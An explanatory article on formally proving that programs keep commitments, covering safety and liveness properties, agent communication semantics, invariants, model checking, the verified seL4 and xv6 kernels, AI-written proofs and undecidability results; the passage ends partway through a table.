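# Proving that a program will keep its commitments, and the limits of such proofs for learning systems

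## What does it mean for a program in a given state to be committed to something?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will and will not do. Unlike testing, a proof covers every input, not just the ones somebody thought to try. People want this assurance when they must rely on what a program does later. Sometimes another program must rely on it, as when software agents bid, pay and book with one another on behalf of owners who have never met.

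Suppose an escrow program, which holds a buyer's money while a sale goes through, sends the buyer's purchasing program the message "I will not release the money until the goods arrive", which has the form "I will not do A until B". If a person said this, we would ask about their sincerity and strength of will. A program's code and memory together determine what it will do for every input it might receive, so whether the message is true is already settled when the program sends it, and someone could in principle prove it. Such proofs work well for much ordinary software, but they are subject to limits that logicians found in the 1930s. They also become very hard for learning systems, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) that training on data has set and may still be changing.

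### Programs, states and runs

A program is a fixed set of instructions that determines the next state and action for each state and input. Its state at a given moment consists of its place in the code and the contents of its memory, including any learned weights. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, finite or endless, that the program can go through. Most programs have many possible runs because their inputs can vary.

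A commitment is a stated condition on a program's future actions. A program in a given state is committed to the condition if every run from that state meets it. A specification is a commitment written in a formal language so that we can write proofs about it.

Whether a program is committed to something depends on its state as well as its code. The escrow program might keep a variable called *arrived*, which starts at 0 and is set to 1 when a courier confirms delivery. When the seller asks for the money, the program pays if *arrived* is 1 and refuses otherwise. If *arrived* is 0, no run from that state reaches a payment before a confirmation, so the program is committed to waiting for one. But if the same code begins a second sale with *arrived* still at 1 from the first, the seller can ask for the money immediately and the program will pay. The code is the same, but the program is no longer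 committed to waiting, so the message is now false.

### Safety and liveness

Conditions on runs come in two basic kinds. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described both in 1977, and they are still standard in his *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2026). The usual formal treatment comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985). *Defining Liveness* models a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its sequences are in the set.

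A safety property has the form "this never happens". One example is that the escrow program never pays before a confirmation. A violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. Formally, if a run violates the property, then some finite initial part of that run cannot be continued in any way that satisfies the property.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that every request for a refund gets an answer. However long a customer has waited, the answer may still come. The definition therefore requires that every finite stretch of execution have at least one continuation that satisfies the property, which means that nobody can detect a violation by watching for a finite time.

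Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but not in P. The overlap of S and L is then exactly P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite stretch had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in S and outside P, so removing them from S would give a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S. The theorem is useful because the two parts call for different methods of proof.

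"I will not do A until B" is a pure safety property. The program can break this commitment only by doing A before B, and the violation happens at that moment. If B never comes and the program never does A, it hasn't broken the commitment.

### The conformance problem

In the 1990s several groups designed languages in which programs from different makers could exchange messages like the escrow program's. The best known were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the language of the standards body FIPA (Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents). Such a language is of little use unless its messages mean the same thing whoever sends them. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, therefore asked for meanings that would let an independent observer determine whether a program conforms to them. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement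 a Communication Language*, asks whether a given program respects a language's fixed meaning whenever it uses the language.

If the meaning of a message is a condition that its sender must satisfy, that condition can serve as a specification, and proving that the sender satisfies it is ordinary program verification. This did not work for KQML and the FIPA language. Their designers had borrowed from the philosophy of speech acts, which treats an utterance as an action that a speaker takes because of certain beliefs and intentions. In Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin's 1994 account of KQML, a program may tell another that X only if it believes X and knows that the receiver wants to learn of this belief.

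In an arbitrary program, nothing in the code or memory corresponds to the word "belief". *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) describes the case of an old piece of software inside a wrapper that lets it send KQML messages. Nobody has defined when such a component believes anything, so nobody can prove that it uses KQML properly. One solution is to define belief for a single programming language, as Vieira and colleagues do for AgentSpeak, in which every program carries an explicit list of statements that count as its beliefs. They acknowledge the drawback that the result formally covers only AgentSpeak programs.

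Wooldridge instead replaces belief with a notion of knowledge that makes sense for any program. In the underlying model, each program is a graph whose nodes are control points, the places in the code where execution can be. Each arrow is a statement, with a guard (a test on memory that must succeed before the statement can execute) and an action that may change the memory. Memory is a finite set of variables holding whole numbers. A program's local state is its control point and its memory, which is what "state" has meant so far. The local states of all the programs make up the global state. At each step, one program executes one statement whose guard holds, and the others stay as they are. A run is an endless sequence of such steps from the starting point.

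The language has four types of message. A program may send "inform" only if it knows the content, and "ask-whether" only if it does not know the answer. The other two concern future conduct. A program may send "refrain", with an action A and a condition B, only if it knows

(not do A) W B

where W means "until, if ever". The formula is true from a given moment of a run if B comes true at some point and the program does not do A before then, or if the program never does A at all.

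### What "knows" means

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the standard definition of knowledge in the theory of distributed systems. It starts from the set of all runs that the programs and their surroundings allow. A program knows a fact at some moment if and only if the fact is true in every situation, reachable in any of those runs, in which the program's own state is the same, because that state is all the information it has. The definition does not require a mind, and Moses applies it even to the switch of a bed lamp, which in the OFF position knows that the lamp is not lit.

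Substituting this into the rule for "refrain" gives the earlier definition of commitment, that whenever the program is in this state, the run that follows has no A before B.

What a program is committed to therefore depends on which runs are allowed. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it reaches him one step later. If delivery always takes exactly one step, Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has the message. If messages can be lost, she doesn't know this, even though the same events have happened. Similarly, if couriers confirm only real deliveries in every allowed run, the escrow program is committed to holding the money until the goods arrive. If a courier confirms by mistake in even one allowed run, the program is committed only to holding the money until a confirmation arrives, which is a weaker guarantee for the buyer.

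Wooldridge's formal model evaluates "knows" more narrowly, within a single run. It compares the present moment only with other moments of that run at which the program's state is the same. A program with a running log never has the same state twice, so in this model it would know every truth about its run, including truths that depend on inputs it has yet to receive. It could then never properly send "ask-whether", since the rule for that message requires that the sender not know the answer. The definition over all runs avoids this problem and is the sensible one to use when reading the rules.

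For messages about future conduct, the choice matters less than it might seem, because of a theorem that Moses calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. Suppose that a program's own state determines whether it performs some action, and that a certain condition holds in every run whenever the program performs it. Then the program also knows that the condition holds whenever it performs the action. To prove this, suppose the program acts without knowing that the condition holds. Then there is some other reachable situation in which the program is in the same state but the condition is false. Because its state is the same, the program acts there too, which contradicts the assumption that the condition holds whenever it acts.

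Suppose the action is sending "refrain". If the message is true in every run in which the program sends it, the program automatically knows that it is true, because "knows" in the rule means only that the message is true in all those runs.

Once the message has gone out, the program may do A only if B has happened, so by the same theorem it must *know* that B has happened before it does A. A program that cannot reliably detect B will therefore sometimes have to hold back from A even when B has happened. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers in credit. When the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank, it refuses Alice a modest sum even though her account is full, because its state is the same as it would be if the account were empty.

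### The meaning of "commit"

With "commit" the sender guarantees to do A before B comes true, as in "I will refund your deposit before your account closes". The rule in Wooldridge is that the sender must know the negation of the "refrain" formula:

not ((not do A) W B)

The formula inside the brackets is true if the program never does A, or if B comes true with no A before it. For the negation to hold, then, the program must do A at some moment, and B must stay false up to and including the moment of the first A. In other words, B stays false until the program does A, or in symbols (not B) U (do A and not B), where U is an "until" whose second part must eventually come true.

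Wooldridge comments on the rule that W leaves room for B never to come true, "and hence that α is never executed", α being the action. The first half of the comment is right. The second half does not follow, because the formula is false in any run without A. To get what the comment describes, one would have to write U in place of W inside the negation. The two versions agree on three of the four possible courses of events and part on the last:

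| What happens in the run | not ((not do A) W B), the rule as written | not ((not do A) U B), the rule as the comment has it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, then the account closes | kept | kept |
| The account closes with no refund before it | broken | broken |
| Refund, and the account never closes | kept | kept |
| No refund, and the account never closes | broken | kept |

The rule as written better fits the paper's earlier informal description, that the sender guarantees to perform the action before the condition is true. The case of a customer who never closes the account and never gets the deposit back probably supports that description.

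The one-letter difference between the comment and the rule changes what a proof has to show. The version in the comment is a safety property, which fails only at the moment when the account closes with the deposit still unpaid. The rule as written also has a liveness part, which requires that the refund eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of a property that combines safety and liveness and is neither one alone. A proof of the rule must therefore show that the program eventually pays the refund and that the account doesn't close before then.

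In any single run, exactly one of the conditions for "refrain" and "commit" holds, since each is the negation of the other. But the program may not know which one. As long as its state is compatible with both kinds of run, it may send neither message. Wooldridge gives an eight-line program that respects these rules, and the claim that it does so refers only to code and memory, not to beliefs.

### Commitments as public facts

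In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh also rejects meanings based on beliefs and intentions. His practical objection goes further than the one about missing source code, because under current theories of belief and intention, even someone who knows every detail of how a program is built cannot determine uniquely what it believes. His philosophical objection is that communication is public. For example, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, whatever the person intended.

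Singh therefore treats a commitment as a relation among three parties rather than as something inside the program. A debtor makes the commitment to a creditor, and the third party, the context, is the wider group within which the two deal with each other. Sending a message creates such commitments. A program that promises something becomes committed, towards the creditor, to the claims that the thing will happen and that the program intends to bring it about. Towards the group, it becomes committed to the claim that it can bring about what it promises. An observer who sees the messages can record these commitments and check each program's conduct against them without reading its code.

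In Singh's sense, the escrow program owes the buyer something from the moment the message goes out, even if its code will pay the seller a second later. Singh accepts that a program may break any commitment, and relies on "metacommitments", which are further commitments to the group, to constrain the breach and perhaps prescribe a substitute. In the sense used here, a program whose code permits early payment was never committed. The ledger helps decide who is in default, but a buyer who wants to know beforehand whether the money is safe has to examine the code.

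The observer's test also has a gap. Singh formalises the promise as a liveness property, which requires only that the thing *eventually* happen. No finite record of messages and actions can show a breach of such a promise, because a debtor that has not delivered may still do so later. A deadline closes the gap by turning the promise into a safety property. If the money is due by noon on Friday, the record up to then shows whether the debtor kept the promise.

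### True, provable, credible

Whether a program is committed to something is a separate question from whether anyone can prove that it is, and from whether another party can be convinced. People easily confuse these three questions when they talk about "verifiable commitments".

Whether a program is committed to something depends only on the program, its state and the runs one has allowed. Moses points out that the definition of knowledge ignores how hard it would be to compute what a program knows, so it can apply even to the lamp switch, which computes nothing.

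A program can be committed to something that nobody is yet able to prove. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and does A if it finds them. A copy written in 1970 was committed to never doing A, because no such numbers exist. But that statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody could prove it for over twenty years, until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. If a proof system is sound, meaning that it never certifies anything false, a proof guarantees that the specification is true, though people may misread the specification. Someone who had read only the comment on "commit" would misunderstand what a proof of the formula guarantees.

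The buyer's program may see neither the code nor the proof. In Wooldridge's language, a "refrain" message ideally results in the receiver knowing what the sender knows, but no rule requires this result. Whether the receiver does know depends on which runs are possible. Receiving the message is enough if every program that could have sent it respects the rule, but not if a faulty or dishonest program could have sent the same words. In that case, the buyer's program is in the same position as the cash machine that cannot reach the bank.

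*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining among future AI systems, builds its definition around this last question. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to get others to hold a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. An agent can do this by showing a proof or, in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses, by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the car. The essay allows that an agent's model of itself may not match what it ends up doing. The agent and its partners can then share a wrong forecast of what its code will do. The opposite failure can occur without anyone making an error. A company may hold a valid proof about code it will not publish, in which case the buyer's program still has only the message to rely on.

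## How is a commitment proved for an ordinary program?

A proof that a program will keep a commitment must cover every possible run from the program's present state. There are usually too many runs to check one by one, so the standard method is to reason about single steps using an invariant, which is a statement about the state that is true at the start and stays true after every step. If the invariant rules out a breach of the commitment, then no run contains a breach, however long it is.

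To prove that the escrow program never pays before a courier confirms delivery, one might try the invariant "*arrived* is 1 only if a courier has confirmed delivery in the current sale". Confirmations, payments and refusals all preserve this invariant, but starting a second sale doesn't, because *arrived* may still be 1 from the first. The proof fails at the step where the bug is. Adding an instruction that resets *arrived* to 0 at the start of each sale fixes both the program and the proof.

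### An eight-line program

The program that Wooldridge uses as an example sets x to 5, promises not to announce "x is over 6" until x equals 7, and then counts up by one. Wooldridge only sketches a proof that it respects the rules of his language. For the promise on line 3, the full proof fits in a table:

| Line | Instruction | Possible values of x when the program gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | set x to 5 | the starting value, whatever it is |
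| 1 | if x = 5, go to line 3 | 5 |
| 2 | announce "x is not 5" | none, since the program never gets here |
| 3 | promise not to announce "x is over 6" until x = 7 | 5 |
| 4 | if x > 6, go to line 7 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| 5 | add 1 to x | 5 or 6 |
| 6 | go to line 4 | 6 or 7 |
| 7 | announce "x is over 6" | 7 |

The invariant is that x always has one of the values listed for the line the program is on. It is true at the start, because the table allows any value on line 0. Checking the lines in order shows that every step preserves it. Line 0 makes x equal to 5, the value listed for line 1. With x at 5, the program must jump from line 1 to line 3, so it never gets to line 2. Sending the promise doesn't change x, so the program reaches line 4 with x at 5. From line 4 it goes to line 7 only if x is over 6, and the only listed value over 6 is 7. If x is 5 or 6, it goes on to line 5, where adding 1 gives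 6 or 7, as listed for line 6. Line 6 sends the program back to line 4, where the table allows both values.

The program can make the announcement only on line 7, where x is 7, so it keeps its promise in every run. By Moses's theorem on preconditions, the program also knows that the promise is true when it makes the announcement, as Wooldridge's rule requires.

Finding the right invariant is the hard part, because a statement can be true in every run and still not work as one. For example, "whenever the program is on line 7, x is 7" is true in every run from the start, and it is all we want to know. But if the program were on line 4 with x at 8, the statement would be true (the program isn't on line 7), and one step later it would be false. That never happens, but the statement doesn't rule it out. To get a statement that each step preserves, we have to add facts about lines 4, 5 and 6, which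 nobody cares about for their own sake. In large programs, most of the work goes into finding such extra facts.

### Same code, different state

Now suppose the program really is on line 4 with x at 8, perhaps because a hardware fault has changed its memory since it sent the promise. It jumps to line 7 and announces "x is over 6", although x has not been 7. The announcement is true, but the program has broken its promise. Wooldridge's variables hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, so on line 4 the program is committed for exactly eight values of x, from 0 to 7.

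Changing the code can have the same effect. If line 5 adds 3 instead of 1, x goes from 5 to 8, and the program again makes the announcement without x ever being 7. The proof fails at line 5 because 8 is not among the values listed for line 6. If we add 8 to that list, the proof fails at line 7 instead. Adding 2 at line 5 would be harmless, because x would go from 5 to 7.

A proof covers a program together with a set of states. Anyone who relies on it needs to know that the running program is the one the proof covers and that its state is in the set.

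### Hoare triples

A line-by-line table is impractical for a program of thousands of lines. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation that lets people prove a program correct piece by piece. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For line 5, one such triple is

{x ≤ 6} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 7}

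Each kind of instruction has its own rule. For an assignment, one substitutes the new value for the variable in the desired postcondition. For example, if the assignment is "x := x + 1", the postcondition "x ≤ 7" becomes "x + 1 ≤ 7", which is the same as "x ≤ 6". For a loop, one chooses a statement I and shows that if I is true and the loop continues, one pass through the body leaves I true. When the loop ends, I is still true and the condition for continuing is false.

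The loop in lines 4 to 6 runs while x ≤ 6. Let I be "x ≤ 7". The triple above shows that each pass preserves I. When the loop ends, x is at most 7 and greater than 6, so x is 7. This matches the table but doesn't require listing the values.

Once someone has proved a triple for a function, the rest of the proof can use the triple and ignore the function's code. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, works this way. Programmers write postconditions in "ensures" clauses and supply loop invariants where necessary, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof.

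A Hoare triple of this kind applies only if C finishes, so code that loops forever satisfies every triple, including one whose postcondition is that the commitment has been kept.

### Searching every state

A computer can also build the table without help. A model checker starts from the program's present state, finds every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and so on until there are no new ones. If no state breaks the commitment, the search is a proof. If one does, the tool can print the run that leads to it, which is often more useful to a programmer than a failed proof. For a commitment of the form "not A until B", the checker adds one bit to the state to record whether B has happened yet. The eight-line program has only twelve reachable states, counting the one in which it has stopped, so the search is almost instant.

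The number of possible states grows fast with the size of the program, which is called the state explosion problem. A single 32-bit variable has about 4.3 billion possible values, and ten of them have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When programs run side by side, the number of possible joint states is the product of the number of states each can be in. The eight-line program has 12 states, so ten copies taking turns in any order can have up to 12¹⁰ joint states, or about 62 billion.

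Modern tools reduce the problem by handling large sets of states at once, with formulas such as "x ≤ 6", and by leaving out details that don't affect the commitment. They often succeed, but no tool can settle the question for every program. People now attempt many such proofs automatically. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the organisers of the 15th Competition on Software Verification ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 C tasks. Each task pairs a program with one of six properties, such as never using memory it shouldn't or always terminating.

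### Proving that something will happen

Termination is a liveness property, so showing that the program avoids bad states doesn't prove it. If the number of states is finite, a model checker can look for a loop in which the program could run forever without doing what it should. The other method, a ranking argument, is to find a whole-number quantity that never falls below zero and gets smaller on every pass through the loop. It can fall only finitely many times, so the loop must end. Alan Turing used both invariants and a falling quantity in 1949 to check a routine for computing factorials.

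In the eight-line program the quantity is 7 − x. It is 2 when the program first reaches line 4, then 1, then 0, at which point the program leaves the loop and makes its announcement.

The promise on line 3 doesn't need this argument, because a program that never announces anything keeps it. If line 3 were instead a commitment in Wooldridge's sense, such as "I will announce 'x is over 6' before x equals 8", the proof would need the invariant to show that x never reaches 8 and the ranking argument to show that the announcement happens. If line 5 added 0, x would stay at 5 forever, so the program would keep the original promise but break this one.

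Liveness proofs also depend on what other programs do. Wooldridge's definition of a run doesn't guarantee that a particular program ever gets a turn, and a program that sends a message must wait until the receiver accepts it. So the ranking argument can't prove that the announcement comes unless we assume that the program keeps getting turns and that the receiver accepts the promise. The invariant needs neither assumption, so in this respect a promise never to do something is easier to guarantee than a promise to do something.

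### Sending the proof with the code

Finding an invariant can take years, but checking one is routine. In the eight-line program, a recipient of the table only has to confirm that each line leads to values the table allows. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize, and says that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

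George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, uses this difference to let people run programs from suppliers they don't trust. The recipient publishes a policy, such as "the program reads and writes only its own memory". The supplier finds a proof that the program obeys the policy and sends it with the code. The recipient's software works out from the code it received what statement needs a proof, then checks that the supplier's proof establishes it. The recipient doesn't have to trust the tool that found the proof either. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the recipient rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

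This would solve the problem of the buyer whose program has only a message as evidence, if the supplier is willing to hand over the code.

In a related approach, verifiers in the verification competition produce "witnesses", such as the invariants behind a claim that a program is correct, and separate tools check them. According to Beyer and Strejček, these tools analysed 229,118 witnesses in 2026. But for some properties, including memory safety, the competition supports only witnesses of violations, so when a verifier reports that a C program is memory-safe, a second tool has no witness to check.

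### seL4

The best-known large program with a full proof is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the figures for that date. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, though the team thought it could repeat the work in less than ten. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during the verification.

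The central theorem, functional correctness, is that the C code behaves as a formal specification describes and does nothing else. Any safety property proved about the specification, which is much simpler than the code, therefore holds for the code too. The seL4 project lists further theorems for some configurations. One extends the result to the machine code that the processor runs. Another, integrity, is that the kernel never lets an application change data without authorisation, which is a commitment in the sense used here. Integrity holds only if whoever sets up the system hasn't given the applications write access to one another. This condition restricts the theorem to a set of states, as the eight-line program also required.

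The proofs also rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code (in the Arm version), 1,200 lines of code for starting the kernel, and the handling of the processor's caches must all be correct. Devices that can write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, and it leaves out timing, which an attacker may be able to measure. The logic must be consistent and Isabelle must have checked the proof correctly, but the project considers these two assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than the others.

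The bugs found since 2009 fit this division closely. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware. It has also found defects in configurations that have no proof, and rated one of those defects critical. On systems that use the VT-x virtualisation extensions, a program with two kinds of permission that management software often holds could crash the whole machine. The verification still applies only to a single processor core (Heiser, 2026).

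New bugs in 2026 followed the same pattern. The July release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a bug in cache handling, which is on the list of assumptions. The kernel could crash during cache maintenance on some Arm processors because it didn't check whether a piece of memory was still in use. A later release fixed issues that the AI company Anthropic had reported, and the seL4 team says the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. The count of zero defects in the verified code is the project's own, but it is fairly credible because the project is open about defects elsewhere.

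Outside researchers found similar evidence for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. They used a tool called Csmith to search for translation errors in compilers. In a passage that the seL4 project quotes, they report spending about six years of processor time on CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find translation errors.

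### How much of this can AI do?

Almost no one will spend 25 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code, and the labour required is the main reason verified software is rare. AI is well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects mistakes whether a person or an AI makes them.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models had to write both the program and the proof. Their success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs as well as programs. Tegmark cited these figures in his November 2025 talk.

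The Lean figure is now badly out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. With the original method, which allows five attempts (ten on some of the tasks in the original study) and no search tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. Yao then let the model reason before answering, remember its earlier attempts and search a library of known theorems. It solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model per task and 95.0% with fifty. So the 27% reflects how the original study ran the models more than what they could prove. The 95% can't simply replace it, because it covers only a selection of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 was not OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

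Harder tests leave more room. On 77 classical algorithms, *AlgoVeri* reports 40.3% in Dafny for Gemini-3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

AI can also write the much more difficult proofs that real systems need. Hoare's rules work for one program running alone. When several threads share memory, another thread may change x between two steps, and a triple that was true for the code by itself can become false. Concurrent separation logic tracks which thread owns which piece of memory, so that one can reason about each thread separately. Proving a single lemma in Iris, the leading framework for such proofs, can take an expert days. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the statements of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, with up to thirty attempts at each. The agent proved all of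 them, as well as 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections. However, people had decided what the lemmas should state, and human proofs of the Iris lemmas already existed.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel from MIT with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, without an existing proof to follow. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The project took 102 days, including developing its framework, and revealed eleven bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor. The proof goes further than seL4's in some respects, covering startup, assembly code, direct memory access by devices, power failures and eight cores running at once. One of its theorems is that if the user types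 "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply.

This is purely a safety property, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers have not yet proved any liveness properties, or that one process's data can't leak to another. They also had to do much of the thinking, because the agents were good at proofs once the specifications were clear but bad at inventing abstractions. When a goal was vague, an agent could spend days producing lemmas without making progress. But whenever the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. This removes one of the worst burdens of verified software, which is repairing the proof after every change to the code.

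In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* that within two years an AI tool might turn a specification into verified software in an afternoon. That was probably about right for programs the size of the benchmark tasks, but it was too optimistic for a kernel, though 102 days is still remarkably fast.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes Dafny programs. On one set of programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (an "ensures" clause), so there was no stated result for Dafny to prove. Only 1.9% had a postcondition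 that referred to a separately defined specification, though a few of the others may have had good postconditions of their own. The missing postconditions were largely due to the prompt, whose example contained none. A buyer told that the programs were "99% verified" would be misled about how much had been proved.

Even a program that meets its postcondition can be wrong. In an example from the same paper, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and Dafny still accepts the program. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties the proof to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests that the system hadn't been given.

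Careful experts can also miss a flaw in a theorem's assumptions. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the parts were finished. It replied that one wasn't, because the theorem that files survive a crash was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this in the project's notes, in a long list of details that the researchers hadn't read to the end. The proof checker had correctly accepted the theorem, since the proof was valid.

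## Why can no general method settle the question for every program?

Model checkers run out of memory, and people fail to find invariants. No tool can avoid every such failure, because the question is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can take any program, state and specification and always finish and correctly report whether the program is committed. The proof rests on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

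### The halting problem

A computation halts if it eventually stops. Suppose someone had written a program H that takes the code of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program halts on that input. We could then write another program, G, which takes the code of a program and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether the program halts when its input is its own code.
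2. If it halts, loop forever. If it doesn't, stop.

Suppose G runs on its own code. If G halts, then H reported that it halts, so G went into its endless loop and doesn't halt. If G doesn't halt, then H reported that it doesn't, so G halted. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

No universal checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay a seller before a courier confirms delivery, because such a checker could do the job of H, which is impossible. For any computation M and its input, we can write an escrow program that first runs M and, if M halts, pays the seller at once, without waiting for the courier. If M runs forever, the program never pays. The program therefore keeps its commitment exactly when M never halts, so the checker's result would tell us whether M halts.

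### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

The proof starts with a program that runs forever and outputs nothing. We can assume this program lacks the property, because if it has the property, we can argue about the opposite property instead. Let Q be a program that has the property. For any computation M, we can write a program that runs M and, if M halts, then behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property if M halts and lacks it otherwise, so a procedure that decided the property would also decide whether M halts.

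The theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. Anyone can read a program's text to check whether it has fewer than a hundred lines or contains a payment instruction. Such facts can be useful, since a program with no payment instruction never pays early. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, state the theorem too broadly, as covering every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The number of internal states is a non-trivial property, but it can be found by counting them.

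### A program whose safety is an open problem

The computation M can be a search that mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does a forbidden act if it finds an even number that isn't such a sum. The code is short and easy to follow, and the program keeps its commitment if and only if the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is still open, so nobody can certify the program yet.

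Testing doesn't settle the matter, because a test finds only counterexamples that come up before it ends. Pérez-Acle tested the program with limits of up to a million steps, and it passed every time. A similar program, which searched for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001, so the test can detect failures that occur within its limit.

New mathematics can make it possible to certify a program that could not be certified before, as it did for the program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture in September 2026. The weaker version states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats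 (8 has three). A program that searches for a counterexample to it can now be proved safe.

The Riemann hypothesis, about how the primes are distributed, is equivalent to a statement that a computer could refute by finding one bad number. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis, which also proved that a program searching for such a number will never find one. Their proof is about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A universal checker would have determined this from the search program alone, which is only a few lines long.

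A certificate for the Goldbach program could also prove the wrong statement, as happened with the xv6 theorem about crashes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the conjecture in Lean by replacing an exact equation with a subtraction that stops at zero. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 up. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true.

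### Confirming breaches and confirming compliance

Requiring a tool that always finishes may be too strict, so Pérez-Acle also considers a weaker requirement. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper consults a rulebook before letting each one run. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence, such as a formal proof, that a machine can check in finite time, but the search for a certificate may go on forever. A group of programs is confirmable if some sound rulebook has a certificate for every program in the group.

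We can confirm that a computation halts by running it until it stops, and the number of steps it took is the certificate. No general method can confirm every computation that never halts. If one existed, we could run any computation while searching for a certificate that it never halts. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

Pérez-Acle applies this to three rules. Safety requires the program never to do the forbidden act. Confidentiality requires it to publish the same things whether its secret value is 0 or 1. Response requires it to eventually answer every request. For each rule, the table gives programs built around a computation M that keep or break the rule exactly when M never halts. A rulebook that could confirm all such cases could also confirm, for every computation that never halts, that it never halts.

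| Rule | A program that keeps the rule exactly when M never halts | A program that breaks the rule exactly when M never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Run M. If it halts, do the forbidden act. | None. Running a program is enough to confirm any breach. |
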